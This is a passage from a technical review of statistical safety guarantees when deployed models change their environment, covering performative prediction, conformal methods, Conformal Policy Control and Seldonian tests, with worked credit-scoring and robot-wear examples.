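They bounded the sensitivity by counting how many outcomes a small move of the threshold can change. A band of predictions 0.01 wide contains at most 3.2% of defaulters, and defaulters are 43.2% of applicants, so moving the threshold by 0.01 changes the loss by at most about 0.0138. The sensitivity is therefore at most 1.38.

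With $\tau=1$ and $\tau=2$, almost no runs failed. The final loss also stayed under control at $\tau=0.5$ and $\tau=0.8$, which are well below the bound. The failure rate passed 10% as $\tau$ fell from 0.5 to 0.2, so the environment's response in these runs was probably much weaker than the worst case. Larger values of $\tau$ gave smaller steps and longer runs.

A second experiment limited the average cost of the worst 10% of cases, using the dataset's real default rate of 6.4%. The lower default rate cut the sensitivity to 0.205. But a shift in the average cost can fall entirely on the worst tenth of cases, where it counts ten times as much, so the theorem requires $\tau\ge2.05$. Most borrowers repay, and their records give no information about the worst cases, so Li and colleagues used 10,000 records per round. At $\tau=2$ the runs ended in the permitted range.

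These results confirm that the procedure behaves as the proof predicts when the response has a known form. The experimenters could calculate the sensitivity because they had defined the response. A bank would have to guess it. Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to estimate a plausible range for the sensitivity and choosing a high enough $\tau$.

*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) studies a learner who knows the parameters of the response only to within an interval. Its error bound contains a term proportional to the uncertainty about those parameters, and the paper proves that no amount of data from the original distribution removes this dependence.

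The procedure has other limits that matter for policies. It adjusts only one number, a threshold, and raising it must never increase the loss. It must start from a threshold with zero loss. It also assumes, incorrectly when motors wear, that the data depend only on the current threshold, so that the records from one round capture the full response to it.

### Coverage and confidence intervals after retraining

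Other researchers have looked for guarantees that hold once repeated retraining has settled. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study when a prediction region can have its stated coverage on the data that a performatively stable model produces.

Whether a safety guarantee is possible depends on a sensitivity $\varepsilon$, which bounds how much the probability of any event can change per unit change in the model. If $\varepsilon\ge1$, no procedure can guarantee both the stated coverage and a region that excludes anything for every environment with that sensitivity. If $\varepsilon<1$, a procedure can guarantee both, but the data needed for a given accuracy grow as $1/(1-\varepsilon)^2$, so $\varepsilon=0.5$ requires four times as much data as $\varepsilon=0$, and $\varepsilon=0.9$ requires 100 times as much.

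The number of records needed rises because feedback enlarges small differences. Suppose the default rate is $a+0.9\theta$, where $\theta$ is the rate that the bank predicts. The stable prediction is $a/(1-0.9)$, or ten times $a$. If $a$ is 3%, the default rate settles at 30%, and if $a$ is 4%, it settles at 40%. To know the final rate to within a point, the bank must know $a$ to within a tenth of a point, which takes 100 times as many records as knowing $a$ to within a point. At $\varepsilon=1$, two environments that are almost impossible to tell apart can end at opposite extremes.

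Their simulations fit this pattern. The number of records needed to bring the coverage error below 0.02 rose from around 200 with no feedback to roughly 1,300 at $\varepsilon=0.7$. On the same public credit data that Li and colleagues used, with simulated manipulation by applicants, the coverage of regions calibrated on the old data fell well below the stated 90%. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90% but made the regions wider.

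Li and colleagues' procedure does not require sensitivity to stay below such a bound, because it only has to stay under a limit at each step and does not have to find an equilibrium. Mahrous and Di Pietro's guarantee does not cover the models that the operator deploys before retraining settles.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, construct confidence regions for the models themselves. Each model's error affects the data used to fit the next model, so part of the error carries over, but an ordinary confidence interval includes only the latest round's sampling error. In the simplest case, each round passes on a fraction $\rho$ of the previous error and adds new error with variance $\sigma^2$, so after many rounds the total variance is $\sigma^2/(1-\rho^2)$. With $\rho=0.8$, the standard error is 1.67 times the one calculated from the latest round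 alone, and an ordinary 95% interval contains the stable model only about 76% of the time.

To correct for this, the method estimates how the data respond to the model by deploying slightly altered versions of the model, which avoids modelling the whole response. The tests covered a synthetic example, a simulated school programme and a system that chooses which language model should answer each question. In all three, ordinary intervals could cover the stable model far less often than stated. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) found in its own simulations that the problem nearly disappears when sensitivity is very low, at 0.01 or 0.05.

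These intervals are for a model's parameters, whereas a safety test under active drift would need a lower bound on a policy's future performance. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to give such a bound.

### Limiting how far a policy can move

Conformal Policy Control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, does handle policies. It takes a safe policy $\pi_0$ and an optimised but untested policy $\pi$, and builds a compromise between them by capping how much more often the new policy may choose any action:

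$$\pi^{(u)}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi(a\mid s),\ u\,\pi_0(a\mid s)\big)$$

Suppose the safe policy runs the robot on 10% of days and the optimised policy runs it on 90%. A cap of $u=1/9$ gives the safe policy. The robot runs on a third of days at $u=0.5$ and on half of days at $u=1$, and a cap of $u=9$ gives the optimised policy.

The method estimates the loss at each cap by applying importance weights to the safe policy's records, and adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss as a precaution. It starts from the smallest cap, raises it gradually and stops before the estimate first exceeds $\alpha$. It rejects any cap larger than one that failed, even if the larger cap looks safe, because the loss may rise and fall as the cap changes. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss is then at most $\alpha$ plus a small term, which depends on how much replacing one record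 would change the chosen cap. The proof requires exact weights, but the experiments use approximate ones.

They report three applications:

- **Medical answers.** They broke a language model's answers into separate claims and dropped those with low confidence. The share of false claims among the rest stayed at or below every target they set, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This experiment set a threshold on claims and didn't involve a change of policy.
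- **Choosing data to learn from.** On three tabular datasets, a learner picked which records to train on next, and some records were off limits. The method kept the rate of forbidden picks at the 20% target, and in some cases the learner ended up more accurate than one with no limit.
- **Sequence design.** A small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of molecule design. Without the cap, over 80% of proposals became unusable. Limits above 0.6 stabilised the search and gave slightly better final results, probably because the search wasted fewer trials.

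The correct answers, datasets and scoring function stayed the same whatever the policy did, so the experiments never tested a response from the environment. *When Better Gets Worse* uses one bound for the mismatch between calibration data and later data, and a separate error term for how much deploying a candidate changes its value. Conformal Policy Control assumes a fixed environment, so it addresses only the mismatch. A low cap probably keeps the environment's response small too, but the method doesn't measure that response.

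Prinster and colleagues also limit the loss averaged over all the datasets the operator might have collected, while a Seldonian algorithm limits the probability that the policy it returns has too high a loss. Suppose the loss limit is $\alpha=0.10$ and the Seldonian guarantee allows a policy to exceed it with probability at most $\delta=0.05$. A procedure that returns a policy with a loss of 0.05 in 90% of runs and 0.55 in the rest has an average loss of exactly 0.10, so it satisfies the average guarantee. But it exceeds $\alpha$ in 10% of runs, twice what the Seldonian guarantee allows. A procedure that returns a policy with a loss of 0.10 in 95% of runs and 1 in the rest satisfies the Seldonian guarantee, but its average loss is 0.145.

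An operator can get the stronger protection from an average guarantee by setting a stricter target. If the average loss is at most 0.005, the loss can exceed 0.10 in at most 5% of runs. That may leave very little room to change the policy. The average guarantee is usually less cautious, and it suits an operator with many separate deployments whose losses offset one another. A hospital that will deploy one insulin policy has more reason to want a Seldonian guarantee. When a candidate policy fails, Conformal Policy Control scales it back, while a Seldonian algorithm keeps the baseline.

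### A margin for a forecast-based test

Nobody appears to have published a forecast-based safety test with an allowance for the environment's response, but Li and colleagues' rule suggests what one could look like. Let $d(\pi,b)$ be the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any action, and suppose the operator knows a number $\tau_L$ such that the response gap after $L$ episodes is at most $\tau_L\,d(\pi,b)$ in size. If the baseline $b$ collected the data, the test deploys $\pi$ only if

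$$\underline J^{\,b}_{\,n+L}(\pi) - \tau_L\, d(\pi,b)\ >\ \overline J^{\,b}_{\,n+L}(b)$$

where the underline and overline mark the lower and upper confidence bounds of the passive forecasts. The left side is then a valid lower bound on what $\pi$ will earn in the environment it produces. If some other policy collected the data, the baseline's forecast needs a margin as well, added to its upper bound.

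The example of the walking and running robot shows how large the margin must be. A policy of always running differs from the baseline by 0.9, because the baseline runs on 10% of days. The table assumes the forecasts are exact.

| Days ahead | Apparent advantage of always running | Loss from the response | Smallest $\tau_L$ that rejects always running | Smallest $\tau_L$ that makes its lower bound valid |
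|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.15 | 1.63 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| 500 | 1.33 | 4.40 | 1.48 | 4.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 5.60 | 1.34 | 6.22 |

At 500 days, any $\tau_L$ above about 1.5 leads to the right decision, but the lower bound is valid only if $\tau_L$ is at least about 4.9. An operator with $\tau_L=2$ would correctly keep the baseline, but their lower bound on the earnings from always running would be too high. The $\tau_L$ needed for a valid bound grows with the horizon until about 1,280 days, when running has nearly destroyed the motor and little further loss is possible.

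A value that works for one candidate may fail for another. For a candidate that runs on 20% of days, the 500-day figure is 5.9, because extra runs reduce reward more while the motor is still in good condition. Covering every candidate requires a value of about 6.1.

Small steps don't help a candidate pass this test. A smaller increase in running frequency reduces the advantage and the margin in the same proportion, so at 500 days the test always compares 1.48 with $\tau_L$, whatever the step size. Small steps helped the bank because its loss started far below a fixed limit, which left room for the loss to rise. A test against the baseline leaves no such room unless the operator sets the performance floor below the baseline's performance, as Thomas and colleagues' original definition allows.

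The margin also makes it harder to approve policies that improve their environment. The passive forecast already underrates always walking, and subtracting a margin lowers its estimate further. With a $\tau_L$ large enough to be valid for every candidate, the robot would never leave its baseline. To approve always walking, the operator would need to estimate the direction of the response, as OPEN does.

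### Learning the response by staged deployment

Engineers commonly introduce a new control system in stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends tests on held-out data, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital copy of the system, then shadow mode, a limited trial and full deployment. In shadow mode, the new policy runs beside the old one and records what it would have done, while the old one makes every decision.

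Shadow mode can't show how the environment responds, because the new policy's actions aren't carried out. Tests on recorded data have the same limitation, and a simulator contains only the responses its designers put into it. An operator can first measure $\tau_L$ in the limited trial.

Suppose the operator switches the single robot to running on 20% of days and compares its rewards with the passive forecast. If daily rewards vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1, the average shortfall takes about 200 days to reach two standard errors, even if the forecast is exact. By then the robot has made about 20 extra runs and permanently lost about 4% of its earning power. If the robot runs every day instead, the shortfall reaches that threshold in about six weeks, but by then the robot has made about 38 extra runs and permanently lost about 7% of its earning power.

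An operator with many identical robots can do much better by switching a few to the new policy and comparing them with the rest over the same days. Corrosion and other passive drift then affect both groups equally, and a ruined motor disables only one robot.

Comparing separate groups works only if each unit responds only to its own treatment. If a delivery company tries a new route planner in 1% of its vans, the planner may find a quick road that stays quick during the trial. When every van uses the planner, that road may fill with traffic. The response to a small trial can therefore be far weaker than the response to full deployment. Cut-offs cause a similar error, because there may be no response until the policy crosses one.

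The operator can get some protection by comparing the measured performance with the passive forecast after every change, and raising $\tau_L$ if the difference is larger than expected. One round is enough for this check in Li and colleagues' setting, but motor wear keeps accumulating afterwards.

### Harm that arrives late

A short horizon makes the margin small, which can mislead an operator who cares about later rewards. In the robot example with a 100-day horizon, a test using the valid $\tau_L$ of 1.47 approves the policy of always running, and repeated tests can keep approving it, as they would with perfect forecasts.

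A fixed floor stops this sooner. Suppose the robot must earn at least 6 a day. Always running passes the first 100-day test, with 6.70, and fails the second, with 5.49. But by then the motor is so worn that the baseline would earn only 5.50 and always walking 5.36. To stay above 6, the robot would have to run on about half its days, which wears the motor further. The bank can always return to a threshold with zero loss, but the robot lost its safe option during a trial that met the floor every day.

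Some harm gives no early sign. If a motor works perfectly until it breaks, any trial that ends before then measures a response of zero, and each longer stage adds false confidence. An operator with a fleet could run the trial on its oldest robots, which would break first, but with a single robot the trial has to last until the motor breaks.

Records can help when the same delay has already passed for other people or machines. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a Seldonian algorithm that learns from historical data how a classifier's predictions relate to their later effects, and limits those effects with high probability, without a simulator or a model of the relationship. A lender with ten years of such records could use it to limit harm that takes five years to appear. The lender would still need an assumption from outside the data if its policy acted in ways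 the records don't contain, or if the harm took twenty years to appear.
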